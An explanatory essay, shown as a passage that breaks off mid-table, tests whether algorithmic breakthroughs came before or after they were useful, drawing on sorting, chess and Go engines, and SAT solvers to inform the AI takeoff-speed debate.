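# Did algorithmic breakthroughs come before or after they were useful? Historical cases and what they imply for AI takeoff

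## The question and how to measure an answer

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input, such as a list of names, into a wanted output, such as the same names in alphabetical order. Most tasks can be done by several algorithms, some of which take far fewer steps than others. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that do the same task equally well with less computation. Algorithms improve less steadily than chips, which got faster fairly smoothly for decades. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers and describes "large, but infrequent improvements".

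People who forecast AI care about this unevenness because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If one idea can cut the computation a task needs by a factor of thousands, one idea might also take AI through much of that period in a single step, making takeoff discontinuous. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement over takeoff speed back to a 2008 debate, in which the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt one.

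In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the effect of better chess software from that of faster hardware (*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*). One commenter thought chess was a bad guide because Christiano had picked a field with slow, consistent progress. The commenter wrote that on other problems, a single paper cuts the computing requirement by a factor of 10²⁰, or takes computers from failing at a task to doing it easily. Christiano replied that he knew of very few examples on problems anyone cared about, and that "in all such cases we found the breakthroughs before they mattered, not after". He asked whether the commenter knew of any.

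Christiano was not denying that enormous leaps exist. His claim is about their timing, and dates can test it.

Christiano later estimated how much algorithmic progress comes from big jumps, in a comment on one of a series of conversations on AI strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, had finished publishing the series by the end of February 2022, according to its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). A reader had suggested that inventing a new algorithm often makes performance jump. Christiano replied that big jumps are rare, even on problems with few researchers and little money, if performance is measured at input sizes that people can actually run. In most cases, he thought, researchers find a decent algorithm quite quickly and then improve it slowly. He roughly estimated that about 10% of progress on problems people care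 about, measured in logarithms, comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement. The 10% shrinks under a stricter definition of "care about". He added that his knowledge of algorithms wasn't that deep, so this is an informed guess and not a measurement.

Measuring progress in logarithms means counting factors, so going from 1,000 seconds to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 10. Suppose a task became a million times faster, which is six tenfold steps. If jumps made up 10% of that progress, they would account for 0.6 of a step, a factor of about 4, and smooth improvement would account for the remaining factor of about 250,000. But jumps would also average 10% across problems if nine in ten never jumped and the tenth made all its progress in one leap. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, and in the second, forecasting AI progress would depend on whether AI is one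 of the rare problems that leap.

Christiano allowed some exceptions. Sometimes an old algorithm already worked well in practice, and the breakthrough was handling the worst case too. Sometimes users need a fixed standard. For example, if one method guarantees 87% of the best possible result and a newer one guarantees 92%, the newer one is far faster for anyone who needs 90%. Extremely niche problems can also be exceptions.

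The reader's example was sorting, where simple methods such as insertion sort are much slower than merge sort on long lists. But the history of sorting, which the reader took from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, fits the argument poorly. In 1890 the US census already used radix sorting, which deals records into piles digit by digit, with a combination of machines and human labour. By 1938 there was a machine for merging ordered stacks of cards. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort, and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort. So there was never a long period when electronic computers had big lists to sort and only slow ways to sort them. The reader conceded that performance advances much more continuously than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and more ideas. The reader then limited the argument to the early period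 in which a field goes from having no algorithm to having a decent one.

A backlog of ideas, meaning known methods that nobody has yet put to use, complicates this picture. Performance can jump long after a method is discovered, when someone finally implements it.

### Why input size decides the size of the jump

Computer scientists compare algorithms by asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. Insertion sort picks up each item in a list in turn and slides it back past the larger ones, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work, and the running time for *n* items is of order *n*². Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half the same way and then merges them. A list of *n* items can be halved about log₂ *n* times, and merging takes about *n* steps at each level, so the running time is of order *n*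 log *n*.

In theory, merge sort reduces the number of steps from *n*² to *n* log₂ *n*, a factor of *n*/log₂ *n*, so the same algorithm saves more on longer lists. The factor is 32/5, or about 6, for 32 items, and about 52,000 for 2²⁰ items (a little over a million).

Real machines complicate the small end. The textbook chapter *An Empirical Comparison of Sorting Algorithms* gives times for both methods on random lists of integers, on a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 chip:

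| Items | Saving on paper | Insertion sort (ms) | Merge sort (ms) | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3× | 0.00023 | 0.00050 | 0.5× |
| 100 | 15× | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.7× |
| 1,000 | 100× | 0.66 | 0.12 | 5.5× |
| 10,000 | 750× | 64.98 | 1.61 | 40× |
| 100,000 | 6,000× | 7,381 | 19.3 | 380× |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000× | 674,420 | 219 | 3,080× |

At 10 and at 100 items, the algorithm with the better growth rate is slower than insertion sort, because insertion sort does so little work per step. The input size above which a new algorithm beats the old one is its crossover size, which here is somewhere between 100 and 1,000 items. In *Drastically improving list.sort() for lists of strings/ints*, a discussion among developers of the Python language, one participant reports that a variant of insertion sort beats *n* log *n* sorting up to around 64 items. Another explains that this figure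 depends mainly on how long it takes to compare two items relative to moving them, and has little to do with the type of machine.

Constant factors also shrink the gain at the large end, from 50,000 in theory to about 3,000 on the chip. Even so, it is mostly safe to ignore them for large inputs. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed actual step counts for the earliest and latest algorithms in 65% of their families, and at a million items the improvements were nearly the same with constants as without. The exceptions can be drastic. They cite the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, a 1990 method for multiplying matrices. As far as they know, neither it nor its successors have been implemented, because the constants are so large. Algorithms like this, which are faster in theory but only on inputs too large ever to arise, are called galactic algorithms.

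The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new one. For the sorting methods in the table, it is about 3,080 at a million items. Because this gain grows with the amount of computation in use, merge sort is a scale-dependent improvement. Many algorithms behave this way. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match to a given item in a collection, Sherry and Thompson calculate a total improvement of 15 times at 100 items and about 4 million times at 100 million. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports the same dependence on scale in language models.

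So a statement like "this paper made solving the problem a million times faster" is incomplete without an input size. It should use the problem size in use, meaning the size of the inputs that people could and did run at the time. For hard problems, this can be small. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, and every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time or longer. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that one instance with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time and needed analysis specific to that instance. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest. This counts as algorithmic progress if the user can accept a route that might be 50% too long. Otherwise, the approximate method does a different and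 easier task.

Two hypothetical histories of sorting illustrate Christiano's claim. In the first, someone invents merge sort while everyone is sorting lists of 32 items, so nobody benefits right away. As computers grow, people move to longer lists and switch from insertion sort to merge sort around the size at which the two are about equally fast, so there is no year in which sorting suddenly gets faster. In the second, businesses spend years sorting a million records by insertion sort, at eleven minutes a run, before someone invents merge sort and cuts the time to a fifth of a second. The claim amounts to saying that real problems nearly always follow the first history.

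A better algorithm changes "the size in use", a problem that Christiano's chess experiment had to deal with. He proposed running the new program on weaker and weaker hardware until it only just beat an old program on the old program's own machine, then giving the old program more and more hardware until it could beat the new one on a modern machine. As an illustration, he suggested that the new program might need 1% of the old hardware, while the old one might need 10,000 times the new hardware. The first result would mean a 100-fold gain for users at the earlier date. The 10,000-fold figure also includes the new software's adaptation to bigger computers, so quoting it as the size of a past jump overstates the jump.

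### Counting a jump in years

A factor of 3,000 is less than two years' progress in a field that improves a hundredfold every year, so AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, measures jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses "discontinuity" for a single step that delivers many years of progress at the previous rate. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are 100 years' worth of progress, which arrived in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

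The same calculation applies to sorting. If the computation needed to sort a list had been halving every two years, merge sort's theoretical sixfold gain at 32 items would equal about five years of progress, which is below the threshold. At a million items, its measured 3,080-fold gain would equal about 23 years, and its theoretical 50,000-fold gain about 31.

However, the result depends heavily on the earlier trend. If sorting had been improving by only 10% a year, even the sixfold gain would equal nearly 20 years of progress. The choice of curve matters as much. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked at 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress. It includes the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was roughly 400 years early if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early on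 a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Many algorithmic breakthroughs have no earlier algorithmic trend to compare them with. AI Impacts does not score a data point with fewer than two earlier ones for this reason, and the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied average only 1.44 improvements after the initial algorithm. When there is no trend, the best available measure is usually the number of years of hardware progress that would have produced the same gain, together with the raw improvement factor.

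### When did the problem start to matter?

Testing Christiano's claim on a particular problem comes down to three questions:

1. When did someone find the key idea? The date of a working implementation can be much later, and a long gap between them points to a backlog.
2. When did the problem become valuable, and what is the evidence?
3. How large was the gain at the input sizes people were then running?

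A breakthrough can be dated from its paper, and a surviving program or a step count is often enough to measure the gain. Value is harder to measure, and sales are about the best evidence of it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, was of commercial interest for a long period, and that distinct releases of commercial software make its progress easy to follow over 21 years. Few problems have such a record. Sherry and Thompson used textbooks instead, and included a family of algorithms if it was important enough to be discussed in any of 57 textbooks. That is a sensible filter for a survey, but it doesn't show when a problem became valuable, and a problem may well be in a textbook because its solution is elegant.

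Demand can also follow the discovery. Sherry and Thompson describe the construction of optimal binary search trees, which arrange records so that the average lookup is as short as possible. The naive method takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth reduced that to *n*³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reached *n* log *n*. The improvement is enormous when measured at a million records, but exponential methods often become impractical at a hundred, so hardly anyone could have been building large optimal trees in 1970. We can't tell from a count of users before 1971 whether the problem didn't matter yet or people wanted the trees and had no way to build them. Treating an absence of users as an absence of interest would concede Christiano's point without evidence. Signs of effort are better evidence: money spent on slow methods, work done by hand, failed attempts, and prizes.

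The boundaries of a problem are also hard to define. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's estimate complained that his view of progress depends on how broadly one defines a field. Heavier-than-air flight was arguably uncrowded in the Wright brothers' time, while flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. Anyone can rescue the claim by narrowing "the problem" until nobody cared about it before the breakthrough. A fair test defines the problem by what its users wanted done, before anyone looks at the size of the jump.

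The choice of cases can also bias the answer. The commenter who started the argument in 2021 suspected that chess looks smooth because Christiano had selected a smooth field. Christiano partly agreed. Board games offer an obvious simple thing to try, so work on them began early, and he thought the same was true of factoring and of SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true. He said he was definitely interested in fields with a huge breakthrough. AI Impacts instead looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts overstate how common jumps are in technology overall.

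## Chess and Go programs

Chess has one of the longest records of any computing problem and one of the clearest measures of progress, the Elo rating, which is used to predict results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half. A 100-point lead means scoring about 64%, and a 200-point lead about 76%. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record.

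A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and evaluating the positions it reaches. A ply is one move by one player. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that if each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead a million. The board never gets bigger, so the problem size in use is the depth engines can search in the time allowed.

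The evaluation can be simple. Claude Shannon, who published the first paper on computer chess in 1950, counted a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and added terms for positional advantages, according to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). The engine then uses a procedure called minimax to work backwards from the far end of its search. On its own turns it picks the move with the highest value, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the reply with the lowest value.

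### The main ideas and when they arrived

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as minimax while examining far fewer positions. Suppose an engine has found that one of its moves leads to an even game, and then finds that one reply to another move wins its rook. It can reject that second move without checking the other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. The saving is largest when the engine searches the best moves first. For a game with 40 moves in every position, Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* gives best-case counts of 3,199 positions instead of 2,560,000 at four plies, and 127,999 instead of 4,096,000,000 at six. The gain grows from 800-fold at four plies to 32,000-fold at six, so alpha-beta is a scale-dependent improvement.

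John McCarthy proposed alpha-beta pruning at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, after Alex Bernstein had presented his chess program there, and several other researchers reached the idea independently over the next few years. By 1957 Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM 704 computer, taking about eight minutes to look four plies ahead. An 800-fold gain at that depth would equal about 19 years of hardware progress, if hardware doubles in speed every two years. Bernstein's program would have gained less, because it already ignored moves that looked implausible. Alpha-beta pruning, the biggest idea in computer chess, is about as old as the first working programs, so there was no earlier trend for it to break.

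Hash tables are nearly as old. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine can store the positions it has searched and look them up when they recur. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had such a table in 1959, and leading chess programs were using them by the 1970s.

Null-move pruning took longer to become useful. In almost every chess position, making the best move is better than passing. So the engine supposes that the player whose turn it is passes, and searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual. If that player still comes out so far ahead that the opponent would never have allowed the position, the engine abandons the branch. Passing is better only in positions where every move does harm, which are rare outside endgames.

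The saving depends on how many plies the engine cuts from this trial search. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, ran the method on 138 test positions. Cutting two plies instead of one reduced the number of positions searched by a factor of 2.7 at a depth of nine plies and 5.8 at ten. It also solved slightly fewer of the test positions (66 instead of 71 at ten plies), because a shallower trial search can miss a threat.

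David-Tabibi and Netanyahu date null-move pruning to three papers from 1989 to 1993, and say that engines with this kind of pruning have won every world computer championship since 1992. But a 1975 paper on the Soviet program Kaissa had already described a "blank" move that reduced the search. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Cray Blitz, used the cautious one-ply version at the 1989 world championship. In the discussion *Hardware vs Software*, where he posts as bob, he recalls that the two-ply version was bad at depths of four or five plies, because it could turn a five-ply search into a two-ply one and hide almost all tactics. Another participant suspected that this depended on the program. If Hyatt is right, the two-ply version had a crossover size, and most machines of the 1980s were below it.

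An engine using late-move reductions searches the first few moves at each position fully and the rest less deeply, then returns to any late move that turns out to look good. This works because, as the engine author Romstad (2005) explains in *About history pruning*, a move good enough to end the search at a position is usually among the first few that a well-designed engine tries. Programmers had used versions of this technique for years, but it became very popular in 2005, after the engines Fruit and Glaurung included it in publicly readable code (Chess Programming Wiki, *Late Move Reductions*). The published code seems a likelier reason for the timing than faster chips. With these reductions, searching one ply deeper can take less than twice the work. Hyatt estimates that null-move pruning and late-move reductions each add about 80 rating points alone and 120 together in a modern engine.

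The most recent large change replaced the handwritten evaluation with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a small network that learns to evaluate positions from millions of examples. A typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine recomputes only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, introduced the method in 2018. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, adopted it on August 6, 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two evaluations. The NNUE version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, for a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo points.

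Learning to evaluate positions wasn't new either, since Samuel had experimented with it in checkers at the start of the field. But the networks need many examples, which come from running engines on a large scale. One participant in Christiano's discussion also claimed that NNUE wouldn't fit in the memory of a 1997 machine. The NNUE design took about two years to spread from shogi to chess.

### Testing old engines against new ones

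Programmers design engines for the computers they have. An engine tuned for ten-ply searches uses techniques, such as null-move pruning, that would do little at five plies or even do harm. Christiano therefore divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. His test plays an old engine against a new one, first on old hardware and then on new, and only the second match includes the benefit of adaptation. The first match somewhat understates progress if people have stopped writing engines for weak machines.

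In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine and a recent Stockfish as the new one. The new engine would get only as much memory as the old machine had. He also preferred to leave out stored openings and solved endgames if producing them had taken more computing than the old team could have used, because the test would otherwise count the output of big computers as human ingenuity. A similar comparison of old and new SAT solvers had already appeared in 2020.

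A contributor named Hippke had already tried half of this in 2020, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, and reworked it in July 2021 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with no neural network. On a processor with a known rating, the engine scored 3,302 points while searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then matched it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, halved the time again, and repeated this down to about 4,000 positions per move. Individual steps were noisy, so the table shows every second one:

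| Positions per move | Elo rating | Points lost per fourfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

To turn these speeds into dates, Hippke estimated how fast Stockfish 8 would run on old processors. In the 2020 version of the estimate, it would have had a rating of about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common computer in 1997. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. On a 1994 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850.

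The 2021 version used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings, and moved the date for matching Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The PC engines of the time reached that level in about 2006. So better software gained at most about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computation. Hippke warns that the speeds assumed for machines before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. The gap shrinks on even older machines, because no algorithm can do much on a very slow computer.

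Using graphs that Hippke made later, Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the opponent he had chosen. He concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, which means that efficiency doubled every three and a half years over roughly 20 years. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000.

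In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke therefore compared two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Between those years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well.

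Running Stockfish 3 with eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. The full difference between the versions is 379 points on a rating list that includes many engines, and 631 when Stockfish plays only its own earlier versions, which inflates the differences. So hardware explains 30 to 50% of the gain and algorithms explain the rest. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ in slow games. Every step in the table also comes from Stockfish 8 playing itself, so the losses at the bottom are probably too large, and Stockfish 8 is probably stronger on old machines than the table implies.

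A 32-fold gain in eight years is about 54% a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a different method, converting the developers' own ratings into computation, and estimates 55% a year for Stockfish. Both rates are more than double the roughly 22% a year in Christiano's comparison with Fritz. One would expect this difference if much of modern software's advantage appears only on modern machines. But the comparisons cover different periods, and progress may also have sped up once Stockfish's developers could test their changes in thousands of automated games.

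### Was progress as smooth as it looks?

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compares the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a straight line. It finds no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress, and the most notable departure was a jump of four years' progress in 2008.

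Even that jump is partly an artefact. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, just as a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at the time. According to Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress, two rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed huge jumps when the new Rybka appeared, but Hippke said that similar lists don't show the jump.

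AI Impacts also took the series from Wikipedia without verifying it. The series begins almost three decades after alpha-beta and ends two years before NNUE. Its ratings reflect hardware and software together, so they can't show whether a steady rise came from steady progress in both.

A large algorithmic gain can also produce only a small rise in ratings. Near the top of Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 needed 16 times as much computation to rise from 3,205 to 3,302. A sudden 16-fold speedup from a better algorithm would have added only those 97 points. Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019, so the speedup would have looked like less than three years of ordinary progress. A smooth rating curve is therefore weaker evidence against jumps in efficiency than against jumps in playing strength.

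NNUE is a good test because *Estimating Idea Production* describes it as a discontinuity. In the paper's formula, a lead of *d* points equals a factor of e^(*d*/143) in computation, so the 93-point gain equals a factor of 1.9. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, which equals a factor of 2.5. At 55% a year, these gains represent about one and a half and two years of progress. The 55% average includes the jump, so the earlier trend is a fairer comparison. Stockfish gained about 150 points in less than four years between 2016 and the last release before NNUE, which makes the jump worth at most three and a half years. The jump might represent much more computation in slow games, where extra computation adds fewer points. But in playing strength, the jump falls well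 short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14, which is about three years older, at roughly the same quality. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 rating points on its predecessor, and Stockfish 19, released in September, gained up to 44 more. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. Deep Blue was roughly as strong as Kasparov, while *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692, so most of the difference in strength has to come from which positions the engine searches and how well it evaluates them.

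Thompson and colleagues nevertheless find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. This contradicts Hippke less than it seems to, because computers and software improved together for six decades, and the 88% includes the effect of any software progress that rose alongside computing power. Hippke varied hardware and software separately, which gives better evidence of what each contributes, but over a much shorter period.

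### Go

Computer Go began with Albert Zobrist's 1970 dissertation. The first two moves can produce 400 positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so looking ahead quickly takes much more computation in Go. Go also has no equivalent of Shannon's piece values, because the stones are identical and each one's value depends on the stones around it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

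Monte Carlo tree search gave Go programs a usable way to evaluate positions in 2006. From a given position, the program plays many quick, partly random games to the end, called playouts, and counts each side's wins. It then runs more playouts on the moves that have done best so far. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur, but only on a 9 by 9 board instead of the usual 19 by 19.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep neural networks, which suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. In 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo.

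Thompson and colleagues find an average gain of 84 points a year in Go, more than twice the rate in chess. The 1,335 points between Shin and AlphaGo Zero equal about 16 years of progress at that rate. AlphaGo Zero arrived in 2017, only a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. The estimate is rough, because ratings above the human range depend on games between programs and the average includes the jump, but it suggests a discontinuity of more than ten years, larger than any in the chess series. Computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, which leaves more room for changes in method.

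In 1993, Bernd Brügmann described a Go program that chose its moves through random play, but Monte Carlo tree search, which directs the playouts towards promising moves, dates from 2006. The computing power of Go programs has doubled roughly every year since 1990, which implies a 65,000-fold increase by 2006. A search that took one minute in 2006 would have taken about 45 days in 1990. Monte Carlo tree search would therefore probably not have helped much in 1990, but it could well have helped a few years before 2006. Running a 2006 program with the computing power of the late 1990s, as Hippke did in chess, would better show how much earlier the method could have helped.

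The case for hardware is stronger with AlphaGo. Neural networks and learning from self-play were decades old, and AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors and 48 chips designed for neural networks. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the large improvement in Go programs came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, and that the algorithms were comparatively old.

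The hardware explanation applies mostly to training. The same commenter noted that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with just one playout per move, a level older programs can't reach even on large clusters. In chess, Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, would score about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s. Machines of that era could therefore have run at least some of these networks, but training them was far beyond what a games programmer could afford. People following Go still saw a real jump, because growing budgets and old ideas came together within a few years.

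### Did Christiano choose a smooth field?

The commenter who accused Christiano of choosing a field where progress was smooth described chess before AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program of 2017, as an accumulation of narrow tricks with no fundamental insights. Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that chess data are clean largely because the measure of performance has stayed the same. Image recognition researchers, by contrast, have moved on to harder and harder tasks.

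The objection is partly right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and someone who knew only this record would have badly misjudged progress in Go. But the commenter's description starts after alpha-beta, the insight with the largest gain. Progress in chess looks smooth partly because alpha-beta came at the beginning and later ideas, such as the strong form of null-move pruning, became useful gradually as searches got deeper.

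Go also shows that progress in board games isn't always smooth. Chess had a decent evaluation function in 1950, before any computer could play a full game, but Go programmers worked for 36 years before they found a comparable one. Go is a harder case for Christiano than chess because people were already trying to solve it. His best defence is that few people cared about Go programs before 2006, or that computers couldn't have used the idea much earlier. The growth in computing power gives the second argument some support. The first is hard to make for Go without also applying it to chess, which Shannon himself said had no practical importance.

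## SAT solvers

SAT solving is another field that Christiano grouped with board games. SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The Polytechnic's *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021) gives the example (A or B) and (not A or B). Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true only if every clause has at least one true part. Setting B to true satisfies both clauses whatever A is, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a third clause, (not B), would make it unsatisfiable.

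Many practical problems translate into this form. In an exam timetable, A might mean that the chemistry exam is on Monday morning, and B that the physics exam is at the same time. The clause (not A or not B) then prevents both exams from being held at that time, because some students take both. A circuit designer can write a formula that is satisfiable only if the circuit can give a wrong answer.

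A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT formula would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, but the formulas people want to solve usually have a lot of structure, and programs called SAT solvers exploit it.

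### From backtracking to clause learning

In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a procedure for proving theorems by computer. Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland turned it into a backtracking search in 1962, now known as DPLL after all four. The solver guesses a value for one variable. Every clause needs at least one true part, so if all but one are false, the solver makes the remaining part true. This step, called unit propagation, often forces further values in turn. If every part of a clause is false, the solver goes back to its most recent guess and tries the other value.

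Take a formula with five clauses:

1. (not A or not D or E)
2. (not A or not D or not E)
3. (not A or D or F)
4. (not A or D or not F)
5. (B or C or G)

Suppose the solver guesses that A, B, C and D are all true. Clause 1 forces E to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The solver switches D to false, but then clause 3 forces F to be true, which makes clause 4 false. A can't be true in any solution, but backtracking changes C next and hits the same two dead ends. It then hits them again for both values of C with B false, making eight dead ends before it changes A.

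A solver with clause learning traces each dead end back to the guesses that caused it. At the first dead end, it finds that the contradiction depends on A and D but not on B or C. It adds a new clause, (not A or not D), and jumps straight back to the guess about A. With A true, the new clause forces D to be false, which makes clauses 3 and 4 contradict each other, so A must be false. The solver has hit two dead ends instead of eight. If it had guessed 20 irrelevant variables between A and D instead of two, plain backtracking would have hit about 2.1 million dead ends, while clause learning would still have hit only two. The gain grows with the size of the problem, as it does for alpha-beta pruning in chess.

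João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built clause learning into their solver GRASP in 1996. The general idea was older. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a circuit-analysis program that recorded which combinations of assumptions led to contradictions.

Chaff, a solver from Princeton University, sped up clause-learning solvers in 2001. Solvers spend much of their time on unit propagation, which means finding the values that each guess forces, and rescanning millions of clauses after each guess is slow. Chaff watches only two parts of each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause can't force a value, so the solver can ignore it. When one becomes false, Chaff looks for another part that isn't false to watch instead. If it finds none, the other watched part must be true.

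Chaff also had a new rule for choosing the next guess. The rule gives each variable a score, raises it when a learned clause contains the variable, and regularly shrinks all the scores so that recent conflicts count most. In the example, the first learned clause would raise the scores of A and D but not B and C, which steers the search towards the variables that caused the conflict.

### When SAT became valuable

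For three decades after 1962, SAT mattered mostly to logicians and theorists. The first signs of organised effort on solvers were a SAT competition in 1992 and a second contest in 1992 and 1993, which produced a shared file format and a set of 241 test formulas.

Chip designers funded the development of SAT solvers. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers incorrectly, which cost the company $475 million. Engineers who wanted to prove a design correct mostly used binary decision diagrams, a compressed way of storing a logical function, but these can exhaust a computer's memory on large designs. In 1999 Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking, which uses a SAT formula instead. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the chip can reach a forbidden state within a chosen number of clock cycles. Each additional cycle adds another copy of the circuit's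 logic to the formula, so engineers always had a use for a solver that could handle larger formulas.

GRASP therefore appeared at about the same time as the demand for it. Its inventors presented it at a conference on computer-aided chip design, and Chaff's inventors presented theirs at another five years later. If "the problem" means checking chips, which is what users wanted done, it was valuable before GRASP. That timing fits poorly with Christiano's view. He could reply that the idea of recording contradictions was almost 20 years old by then. But people had been running SAT solvers without it all those years, so this looks more like a backlog of ideas than a breakthrough that was ready when needed.

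### How large were the steps?

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new solvers on both an old and a new computer. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one, bought in 2019, had Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. They used 200 formulas, which came from industry and puzzles or were generated at random. On both machines, they gave each solver 15 minutes per formula and limited memory to 512 megabytes because computers from around 2002 rarely had more.

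They first had to find the old software. Colleagues searched old disks and mailboxes for source code. The source of one important solver, siege, seems to be lost, though the program itself still runs. The table shows how many of the 200 formulas a selection of solvers solved:

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| Satz | 1998 | 7 | 9 |
| zChaff (a version of Chaff) | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
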